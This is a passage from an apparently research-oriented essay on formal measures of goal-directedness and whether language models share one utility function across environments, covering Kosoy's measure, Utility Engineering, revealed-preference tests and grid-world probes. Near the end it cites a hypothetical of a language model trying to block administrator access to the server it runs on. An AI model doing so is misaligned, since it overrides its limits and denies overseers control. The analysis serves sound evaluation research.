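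Under this model, the order of the trials would matter a great deal for Y. If all the red trials came before the blue ones, Y would need only one switch and would look like an agent that changed its mind. If the experimenter mixed the rooms at random, Y would need a switch about every other trial. The switches would soon add more to the description than they saved, and a rule about wall colour would be shorter.

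Using program length alone also creates a theoretical problem. A general-purpose programming language can express an optimiser, so a device can be a program that contains an optimiser and the agent's utility function. This device behaves exactly like the agent, and its description is longer only by the fixed length of the optimiser. The evidence for an agent can therefore never exceed a fixed number of bits, however much behaviour the observer sees.

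Orseau and colleagues suggest replacing Solomonoff's prior for devices with a speed prior, which also penalises programs that take a long time to run. A device that has to plan at every step is then penalised for the time this takes, while an agent's planning adds no penalty. They recognise that this can make everything look like an agent, and suggest correcting for it by doubling the number of bits counted for utility functions. The result can therefore depend heavily on the choice of penalty.

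### Goals that are shorter than the behaviour

Vanessa Kosoy's measure of goal-directed intelligence compares the length of a goal with the difficulty of achieving it. For a policy π, it is

$$g(\pi)=\max_{U,\zeta}\left[\min_{\pi'}C(\pi')-C(U)-D_{KL}(\zeta_0\,\|\,\zeta)\right]$$

Here U is a utility function, ζ is a prior representing the agent's beliefs about its environment, and C is a measure of complexity. The minimum is over all policies π′ that do at least as well as π at maximising U under those beliefs. The last term measures how far the beliefs depart from ζ₀, a standard prior that favours simple environments. Without that term, an observer could explain any behaviour through strange beliefs, such as that a mouse turns left because it thinks every other move would be fatal.

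A policy has a high g if some simple goal, combined with reasonable beliefs, explains why the agent does something that no simple policy could do as well. Policies like "always choose action A" therefore score low. For example, always turning left has a g of about zero, because the policy is about as short to describe as a utility function that rewards left turns. A strong chess player can score much higher, because "win at chess" is far shorter than a description of a policy that beats good opponents.

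The same comparison gives a low score to utility functions that can be built to fit any behaviour. One reader asked Kosoy about a reward function that contains a copy of the agent's policy and rewards the agent only while it does what that policy would do. Wrapping a policy in this way adds very little code, so it seemed that every policy could count as the pursuit of a reward.

Kosoy replied that her measure counts the complexity of the whole reward function, including the policy inside it. The reward is then about as complex as the behaviour, so the difference is again about zero. A high score requires a reward much simpler than the policy. The reader objected that any compression of the reward would compress the policy too, so the policy could never be much more complex than the reward. Kosoy agreed that this is true of rewards that contain a policy, but not of others. The reward "win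 at chess" doesn't contain a list of good moves, so it can be short even if every good policy is complex.

At first, Kosoy thought that program length alone couldn't support this comparison. "Find the best policy for U under beliefs ζ, and follow it" is itself a program, and its length is

$$K(U)+K(\zeta)+O(1)$$

where K is Kolmogorov complexity and O(1) stands for the fixed length of the optimiser. No optimal policy could then be much more complex than its goal and beliefs together, so g could never exceed a constant. This is the same limit that the device containing an optimiser runs into.

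A commenter on Campolo's argument illustrated how program length can hide the difficulty of a task. Suppose a 50,000-byte program, using a 100-byte rule for recognising checkmate, trains a billion-byte neural network to play chess. The network looks enormously complex, but its Kolmogorov complexity is at most about 50,000 bytes because the training program can produce it, even if training takes a year.

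Kosoy's first solution was to count that time. Her complexity measure C is a weighted sum of the length of the program, the time and memory it needs to prepare the policy, and the time and memory the policy needs when it runs. The measure uses the logarithm of the time, so searching through every string of n bits adds about as much to C as writing n bits into the program. Finding good moves can then have a much higher complexity than recognising checkmate, even if a short program does both.

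She later realised that a version without a penalty for computation can also work. The Solomonoff prior averages over every environment that a program can simulate, but no program can calculate this average exactly. If an agent's beliefs take this form, "find the best policy and follow it" is no longer a program that anyone could run, so it no longer limits the complexity of the policy. g is then infinite for a policy that no computable policy can match. This is an idealisation, because no real computer could run such an agent.

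Kosoy presents a revised form of the measure in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda: Status 2023*. A commenter there worried that some strongly goal-directed programs might get low scores. A program that explicitly searches for good actions can be short, and writing in a larger number can make it search far longer. A very capable agent might therefore have a short policy and a low g. Kosoy called this an important point and said it was why she regarded the version that ignores the amount of computation used as a toy model. She said a realistic version would have to include it.

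Using either version on a trained agent would be hard. Xu and Rivera point out that the revised measure requires taking a maximum over all utility functions and all universal machines, the idealised computers that define program length. As a rough substitute for simple goals, they use sparse rewards, which are given in only a few states. Their features and classifiers could tell optimal policies from random ones, but could not distinguish policies for sparse rewards from policies for rewards spread over many states. This suggests that judging the simplicity of a goal from behaviour alone is difficult even in an environment with only 10 states.

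### Whether capable agents have well-defined goals

If several very different goals explained an agent equally well, a high g would show that the agent had some simple goal but not which one. Kosoy conjectured that this stops being a problem for sufficiently intelligent agents. In her formal statement, if two combinations of goal and beliefs both give an agent a very high score, an optimal policy for the second would do almost as well as possible by the standards of the first. The two explanations could differ in detail, but acting on the wrong one would do little harm.

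One critic objected that this doesn't let an observer infer the utility function, because two different functions can have the same optimal policy. Kosoy answered that the aim is to be able to produce behaviour that is good by the agent's own standards, and not necessarily to infer the function. For example, an observer might watch an agent with limited computing power and work out what it would do with more. But in the same reply, she said she thought her formal statement was false, though another version might work.

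Kosoy made a second attempt in 2023, for perfect agents whose beliefs are already known. She conjectured that if the same policy is optimal for two utility functions, the functions must agree locally, apart from their scale and an added constant. A reader asked whether a small change to the utility function, far from anything the agent does, could leave the same policy optimal. Kosoy replied that the conjecture as stated was "obviously false" and gave a counterexample. Changing any utility function to zero after some action that the agent never takes leaves the agent's behaviour optimal, but the new function is not equivalent to the original. She also suggested possible repairs.

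The counterexample matters for comparisons between environments because a new environment may include outcomes that did not affect the agent's earlier choices. Even a repaired conjecture might not determine how the agent values those outcomes.

Even a proof would leave part of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem unsolved, because Kosoy's measure covers only agents that maximise a utility function and so excludes their perverse mouse by assumption.

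### Choices that remain

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, though switching between two general-purpose languages changes it by no more than a constant. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* contrasts this with an earlier measure of intelligence by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which has no such guarantee. The guarantee helps when the differences are large, but Z's two descriptions differ by less than 4 bits at N = 50, or about 1.2 bits after accounting for the separate functions' extra length. A language that encoded "in both rooms" in a few fewer bits could reverse the result. For small experiments, fixing a specific code in advance is therefore safer than relying on the shortest possible program.

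Some researchers reject length as a guide altogether. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024) argues that complexity is a property of a description's form, not its function. It recommends "weak" hypotheses, which rule out as little as possible, and reports that they outperformed simple ones by 110% to 500% in experiments. It also argues that weak hypotheses tend to take simple forms when the vocabulary is finite and all tasks are equally likely. If so, short goals may often generalise well, but because of the vocabulary rather than their length.

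The length of a description depends on which features it can use. Orseau and colleagues' devices can remember their last action, which makes running in circles easy to describe. Without that memory, a device crossing empty floor would receive the same input at every step and could not determine which direction came next. If the triangle used all four directions about equally and met no walls, the device description would rise from 18.0 to about 37.8 nats. The agent's description is 37.5 nats, so the same circles would then look slightly more like the pursuit of a balloon. The utility functions depend on features too, since an agent that pursues something other than a balloon has no short description in this grid.

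*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether a system counts as an agent always depends on a reference frame of this kind. It draws from Dennett one possible way to choose between frames, by how well they predict or explain. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) allows the same system to be interpreted as an agent in many ways, and contrasts this with tests that first need well-defined classes of agents and non-agents. Orseau and colleagues do call their probability subjective and expect it to depend on what the observer knows.

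**The penalty for computation time.** In the chess example, a short program that searches every possible game could replace the trained network. There are around 10¹²⁰ games, according to a well-known estimate by the mathematician Claude Shannon. If each doubling of computation time adds one bit to the description length, the search adds only about 400 bits, so the brute-force description is far shorter than the 400,000-bit training program. If training takes 10²⁰ operations, the trained player has the shorter description only when the penalty exceeds about 1,200 bits per doubling. An observer who sets a low penalty would conclude that perfect chess is easy to describe and is weak evidence of a goal, while one who sets a high penalty would conclude the opposite. Kosoy does not specify these penalties.

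## Measurements on language models

Most of the evidence about whether language models have a utility function shared across environments comes from asking them what they prefer, and some comes from watching a model act in a small environment. None of the studies below computes the unification score, but several measure part of it.

### Asking for preferences

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote one-sentence descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as answers. They usually asked each question ten times and presented the outcomes in both orders, so the answers gave a probability that the model would prefer one outcome to the other.

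They then fitted utilities with a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with its own mean m and variance v, and assumes that the language model picks whichever draw is higher:

$$\Pr(\text{picks }x\text{ over }y)=\Phi\left(\frac{m_x-m_y}{\sqrt{v_x+v_y}}\right)$$

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below z. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the language model prefers x 84% of the time. The soft-optimal rule is similar but uses a single β for all outcomes, whereas the Thurstonian model allows choices about some outcomes to be noisier than choices about others.

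The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, but the Thurstonian model has only about 1,000 parameters, so a good fit was not guaranteed. Mazeika and colleagues checked how often the fitted utilities predicted the preferred outcome in held-out comparisons, and found that this accuracy rose steadily with the size of the language model. Like Brown and Young's test with coloured shapes, this check measures only which outcome a language model prefers, not how strongly.

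Larger models also had fewer cycles, such as preferring a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot, and a parrot to a kayak. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle, compared with 25% if each choice were random. The large models therefore rank the outcomes consistently, but the ranking need not reflect a goal, since a model that always chose whichever description came first alphabetically would also have no cycles.

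Some of the other tests are harder to explain this way. Mazeika and colleagues found that as models became more capable, the utility of a gamble came closer to the average utility of its outcomes. They also wrote 20 small scenarios in which one of two starting situations made a good ending more likely. As models got larger, the utilities of the starting situations more closely matched those of the endings they were likely to lead to. When they made the probabilities unrealistic, for example by having hard work lower the chance of a promotion, the match largely disappeared. The models seem to value some situations as means to good endings, at least when they answer questions about them.

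### Why stated preferences are not actions

The conversation ends the same way whichever letter the model picks, and nobody gives it a kayak, so its choice has no effect on who owns one. If an observer applied MEG with kayak ownership as the target variable, the score would be zero, as it was for the mouse that ran towards cheese behind glass. If the target variable were the letter itself, the score would have the same problem as utilities over a model's own text. The Thurstonian fit avoids both problems by treating the described outcomes as though the model had brought them about.

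That assumption leaves out most of what an agent has to do in an environment. An agent that wants a kayak must work out how to get one and keep trying over many steps. A model could rank kayaks highly in every questionnaire without ever trying to get one.

Mazeika and colleagues took a step towards testing this with open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, while Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, did so 36.6% of the time. This resembles fitting a utility function in one environment and predicting behaviour in another, although the answers are still text. We don't know how many of the other answers a utility function could have predicted, because the researchers did not fit separate utilities to the open-ended answers. If those answers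 were partly random, 60% could be close to the best that any utility function could do.

### Wording, order and roles

If a model's preferences changed with the wording of a question, one utility function could not explain its answers across all wordings. Mazeika and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, rephrased the request, replaced "A" and "B" with other labels, and placed the questions inside long software engineering logs. They fitted utilities to each version separately, and these correlated strongly with one another. A model that ranked outcomes alphabetically would fail this test, because translation would change its ranking.

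This correlation is closer to the unification score than anything else in the paper. It ignores scale, so it stays high if a model has the same preferences in Korean but follows them less reliably. The version of the score in which β can differ between environments but not change sign is similar in this respect. To compute the score itself, the researchers could fit one set of utilities to the answers in all seven languages and compare its gain over guessing with the gain from fitting each language separately.

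The order of the options is a bigger problem. When a model had no clear preference, it often gave the same letter whichever outcome came first. GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues treat this as a way of expressing indifference when the question doesn't offer that option, and they average over both orders before fitting. As evidence, they show that averaging improves the held-out accuracy of the utilities in many models.

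Averaging over the two orders also hides a model's habit of choosing by position. Suppose a model always answers "A", the first option, when choosing between a kayak and a horse. It takes the kayak in one order and the horse in the other, just as mouse Y takes cheese in one room and water in the other. If the observer treats the two orders as two environments, the separate fit is 0.69 nats and the shared fit is zero. Averaging turns these answers into a 50/50 preference, which one utility function fits perfectly. The model may well be indifferent, but its utilities explain none of these answers, and a measure of fit should reflect that.

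A change of role can have a much larger effect. When researchers told a language model to answer as a particular politician, its utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, but its utilities as Sanders and as Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13. The model was doing what the prompt asked, so its behaviour across roles could count as pursuing the single goal of playing the assigned role.

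In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Isaiah Andrews (2026) recommends testing a model for consistency only within a role, because nobody should expect its answers in different roles to agree. This makes sense for checking whether a simulated forecaster contradicts itself. But testing whether a model has a goal of its own across all its roles would require comparing the roles and looking for what stays the same.

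Andrews, Tak and colleagues (2026) found less consistency than Mazeika and colleagues' *Utility Engineering* suggests. Language models widely violated the axioms of expected utility theory, though less so when they reasoned at greater length before answering. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Mazeika and colleagues' tests measure the average size of an error, and a model can make small errors on average and still violate an axiom often.

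Andrews also cites Chadwick and colleagues (2025), who observed that an adversary can exploit a model's intransitive preferences through a series of trades that leaves the model worse off. Even rare cycles make this possible. The 500 outcomes form about 20.7 million triples, so a cycle rate of 0.5% would leave around 100,000 cycles for an adversary to find.

### Choices from many budgets

Economists have long tested whether one utility function can explain a person's purchases at many different prices. They have also run such tests on rats and pigeons, so a mouse can illustrate the method. Suppose a mouse has 12 lever presses to spend each day and uses them all:

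| Day | Price of cheese | Price of water | Mouse takes | Cost of the other day's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 press | 2 presses | 2 cheese, 5 water | 9 presses |
| 2 | 2 presses | 1 press | 5 cheese, 2 water | 9 presses |

On day 1, the mouse could have had the day 2 bundle with three presses to spare, so its choice reveals that it prefers the day 1 bundle. On day 2, its choice reveals the opposite. No utility function that always values more cheese and more water can explain both choices.

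The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids such contradictions, including those that arise through a chain of several choices. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a set of choices satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function explains all of them. (Concave means roughly that the buyer likes mixtures at least as much as extremes.)

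Afriat also proposed a way to measure how badly a record fails, now called the critical cost efficiency index. A chosen bundle counts as revealed preferred to another only if the other would have taken at most a fraction e of the budget. Lowering e removes comparisons, and the index is the largest e at which no contradiction remains. Each of the mouse's bundles would have taken 9 of the 12 presses on the other day, so the index is 0.75. Under some utility function, each choice was therefore at least as good as any bundle that took at least 25% fewer presses.

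This index resembles the unification score. Each set of prices is a small environment, and some utility function explains any single choice that uses up the budget, so fitting a separate utility function to each choice always gives a perfect fit. The index therefore measures only the loss from sharing one utility function. It expresses this loss as wasted money instead of nats, and the worst contradiction determines the result, so one careless choice can lower the index for a whole record. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) states the underlying condition with a separate fraction for each choice, which could help an observer find which choices cause the contradiction.

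In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave this test to GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early OpenAI model. In each task, the model divided 100 points between two goods at random prices. There were four pairs of goods: two risky assets, money now and money in a month, money for itself and money for a stranger, and meat and tomatoes. They computed an index from each set of 25 tasks and ran 100 sets for each pair, for a total of 10,000 tasks. Andrews reports an average index above 0.997 for every pair. The model scored higher than people did on the same test, in an experiment with 347 participants.

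A model can get a high index without weighing up the goods. Anyone who always spends half their points on each good gets a perfect index, because a simple utility function predicts the same choices at all prices.

The result also depended on how the researchers stated the prices. In the main experiment, they told the model how many units one point would buy. When they instead stated how many points one unit would cost, the model's consistency dropped significantly, although the budgets were the same. It also dropped when the model had to choose among 11 listed bundles. Changing the model's stated age, sex or education made little difference to its consistency. But according to Andrews, Wen (2025) found that professional roles such as "economist" substantially reduced compliance with GARP.

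These tests measure consistency within one framing. To test whether one utility function holds across two framings, an observer would pool the choices from both and compute a single index. The pooled index can't exceed the lower of the two separate indices, and if it fell below that, it would show that preferences differ between the framings.

### Would a random chooser pass?

A high index means little if random choices would also produce one. Suppose the mouse with 12 lever presses could buy fractions of a unit and picked a random point on each budget. It would contradict itself only if it took more than four units of water on day 1 and more than four units of cheese on day 2. Each has a probability of one third, so the mouse's choices would be consistent 89% of the time.

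The economist Stephen Bronars proposed the usual check of how hard the test is to pass by chance in 1987. The researcher simulates buyers who choose at random from the same budgets and counts how many violate GARP. More budgets usually make the test harder to pass by chance, since 25 budgets give 300 pairs of choices that could contradict each other. Andrews accepts that the test of GPT-3.5 was demanding enough for its purpose, but notes that it used only two goods and a limited number of budgets, so a harder test is possible.

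Adding goods without adding budgets could make the test easier to pass, however. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions about prices, buyers who divide their money at random almost always satisfy GARP when there are enough goods. A GARP test therefore needs a separate comparison with random behaviour, whereas the unification score already includes one because it counts only improvements over uniform guessing.

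*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that language models can look rational in some narrow domains and fragile in others. It also notes that the theory assumes one agent choosing from explicit budgets, while tests on language models treat the prompt as the budget and the generated text as the purchase. The model never receives the meat or the tomatoes, so the index has the same limitation as the Thurstonian utilities.

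### A language model in a grid

Arghal and colleagues studied the actions of GPT-OSS-20B. In the main experiment, the model saw a text map of a grid and moved one step at a time towards a marked goal square. The grids had five sizes, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and six densities of obstacles, from open floor to mazes without loops. The model attempted 10 grids for each combination of size and density, 10 times each.

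The model chose fewer optimal moves on harder grids. In the grids used for the later analysis of its internal activity, the share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% at the smallest size to 78.7% at the largest, and from 100% on open floor to 66.6% in the mazes without loops. This resembles mouse Z's uneven competence. We can roughly estimate how much it would lower the unification score by assuming that every position has one optimal move out of four and that all mistakes are equally likely. A single error rate for all five sizes would then keep 96% of the predictive gain from separate rates, and a single rate for all six densities would keep 94%. A real score could be lower, because separate utility functions might also capture habits specific to each grid.

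The researchers then reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. A habit of moving left, for example, would help in one version of a grid and hurt in its mirror image. They found no statistically significant difference in performance, which is decent evidence that the model was moving towards the goal square rather than relying on a directional habit.

Another experiment offered two equally short paths to the goal, one of which had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, although the goal alone gives no reason to favour either path. In the grid with the door removed, the figure was 17%. A single utility function that gives the key a little value could explain both results, since the model would usually take the key when doing so adds no steps and usually leave it when fetching it means a detour.

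If we treat each run as a single choice with β = 1, the two-path result implies a utility of 0.72 for the key, and the 17% pickup rate in the other grid implies a penalty of 2.31 for the detour. Two parameters can always fit two results, so this isn't yet evidence for the explanation. But it predicts that doubling the detour penalty would reduce the pickup rate to 2%, which a third grid could test. The existing grids also differ in other ways, so a proper test should change only the length of the detour.

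### Looking inside the model

When an agent makes a bad move, it may have a different goal or a mistaken picture of its surroundings. Arghal and colleagues tried to tell these explanations apart by training probes, small networks that predict what is in each square from the language model's internal activity. The better probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. It found the approximate positions of the agent and the goal but was poor at locating walls.

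The researchers used the probes to reconstruct the model's apparent internal map of the grid, then worked out the best moves on that map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the reconstructed one. This suggests that many mistakes came from an inaccurate map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. Some matches would occur by chance, though, since there are only four moves and more than one may be optimal.

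These probes aren't accurate enough for an observer to improve MEG by predicting the agent's behaviour from its reconstructed map instead of the real one. Averaged over the grid sizes, 86.9% of the model's moves were optimal on the real grid, but only 82.5% on the reconstruction. The match improved when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but this also made it easier for a random move to count as optimal.

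The researchers also trained probes to predict the model's next moves. After the model had reasoned about its move, the best probe predicted the next move 66% of the time, compared with 42% before reasoning and 25% for guessing. The reconstructed map became less accurate after reasoning, so maps and decisions may be best looked for at different times. Finding a plan in the model's activity doesn't show that the plan causes the move. When the researchers altered that activity, the model's choices changed only if they altered all layers at once.

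### Effort across tasks

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, the score for how fully a model uses its abilities is

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{0}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{c}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{0}]}$$

where the three expected returns are the model's own, that of random choice (R₀), and the best possible with the model's capabilities (R_c). If random choice builds a 15 cm tower, full use of the model's abilities would build an 18 cm one, and the model builds a 17 cm one, it scores 0.67.

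Estimating what the model could have done is the hard part. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a noisy measuring tool with no limit on the number of measurements. The researchers first asked it to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made the same errors but always chose the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights. Other tasks involved dividing blocks into two towers of similar height, building the towers despite distractions and random disturbances, and doing all of this when the heights were unknown.

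The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not fully use their abilities, especially when gathering information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then moved on after measuring each one once. Encouraging a model to "really go for it" improved its performance, but it remained far below what its abilities allowed.

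The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Apart from some Gemini models, the order was also similar when the researchers counted measurements or checked whether a model would rebuild a fallen tower. They take this as a sign that goal-directedness is partly a stable property of a model, though all the tasks involved blocks.

Agreement between these scores doesn't show that a model has one goal. Mouse Y is equally goal-directed in both rooms, but its unification score is zero. Each block task also specified a goal, so the results don't show what the models would pursue without one.

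A unification score that sets competence levels in advance could still take them from the capability estimates. The models took too few measurements, and the researchers mention that developers may have trained them to keep their answers short. If so, one goal to test is a utility function that rewards a good tower but subtracts a fixed penalty for each step. It might explain behaviour across the tasks better than a utility function that rewards only the tower. The same penalty would have to explain why the models measured more when estimating height was their only task.

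### Computing the score for a language model

A first experiment could use the grids that Arghal and colleagues built. The target variables would be whether the agent reaches the goal square, whether it holds the key, and how many steps it takes. A shared fit would use one set of utilities for these variables in every grid, while a separate fit would estimate a new set for each grid. The observer could then leave out some grids and predict the agent's behaviour in them from its behaviour in the rest.

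The observer would need the model's action probabilities, and its output probabilities are poor estimates of them. After reasoning, a model usually assigns nearly all the probability to one move, although another run might end with a different one. Arghal and colleagues therefore estimated probabilities by counting moves over repeated runs. With ten runs per grid, positions off the usual route would have little or no data, so an experiment of this kind would need more runs or specially chosen starting positions.

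A laptop could compute the soft-optimal policy exactly for these grids, since even the largest has only 225 squares, or at most 450 states once the state includes whether the agent holds the key. The calculation is harder in richer environments. Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of a language model that tries to block administrator access to the server where it runs. The target variable should be who has access at the end, since what the model writes about access might not match what it does. But an exact calculation would require listing all the states of a real server and working backwards through them, which nobody can do.

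One substitute is to train a separate agent on each candidate utility function, with a bonus for randomness, and use its behaviour to approximate the soft-optimal policy. This takes a lot of computation. In BabyAI, Sapora and colleagues trained agents for 10 million steps on the reward functions that *GRACE* produced, so testing 100 candidates at that rate would take a billion steps. Poor training could also lower or raise the score, depending on whether it worsens the shared fit or the separate fit more. Another option, which needs less computation, is to design environments where each important decision has known consequences, as in Brown and Young's choices between two objects. The observer then needs no long calculation, but learns less about how the agent plans.

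Reward functions written as code could make the search easier to check. If a neural network represents the shared utility function, an observer may not notice that it rewards cheese in red rooms and water in blue ones. In *GRACE*'s Python functions, such a rule would appear as a condition that the observer could read and remove. The observer could also count the condition's length as part of the description.

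In *GRACE*, Sapora and colleagues used a language model to evolve one reward function for many BabyAI tasks. The code became more unified over time, as the model wrote many new components at first but mostly reused existing ones after about ten generations. An agent trained on the resulting reward succeeded in 92% of runs, compared with 95% for one trained on the true reward. This shows that the evolved reward can be used to train an agent to complete the tasks, but not that it predicts an expert's moves.

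Tasks can also share a component without sharing a goal, since every task may need a function that finds the agent's position, whatever its goal. *GRACE* can add terms that reward progress to help an agent learn, which a reader of the code could mistake for goals. The method has more trouble when a state consists of many numbers, as with a simulated humanoid robot, and Sapora and colleagues expect neural networks to remain better at handling raw images. For now, readable rewards are most practical where the target variables are already simple, such as the position of an agent or the contents of a room.
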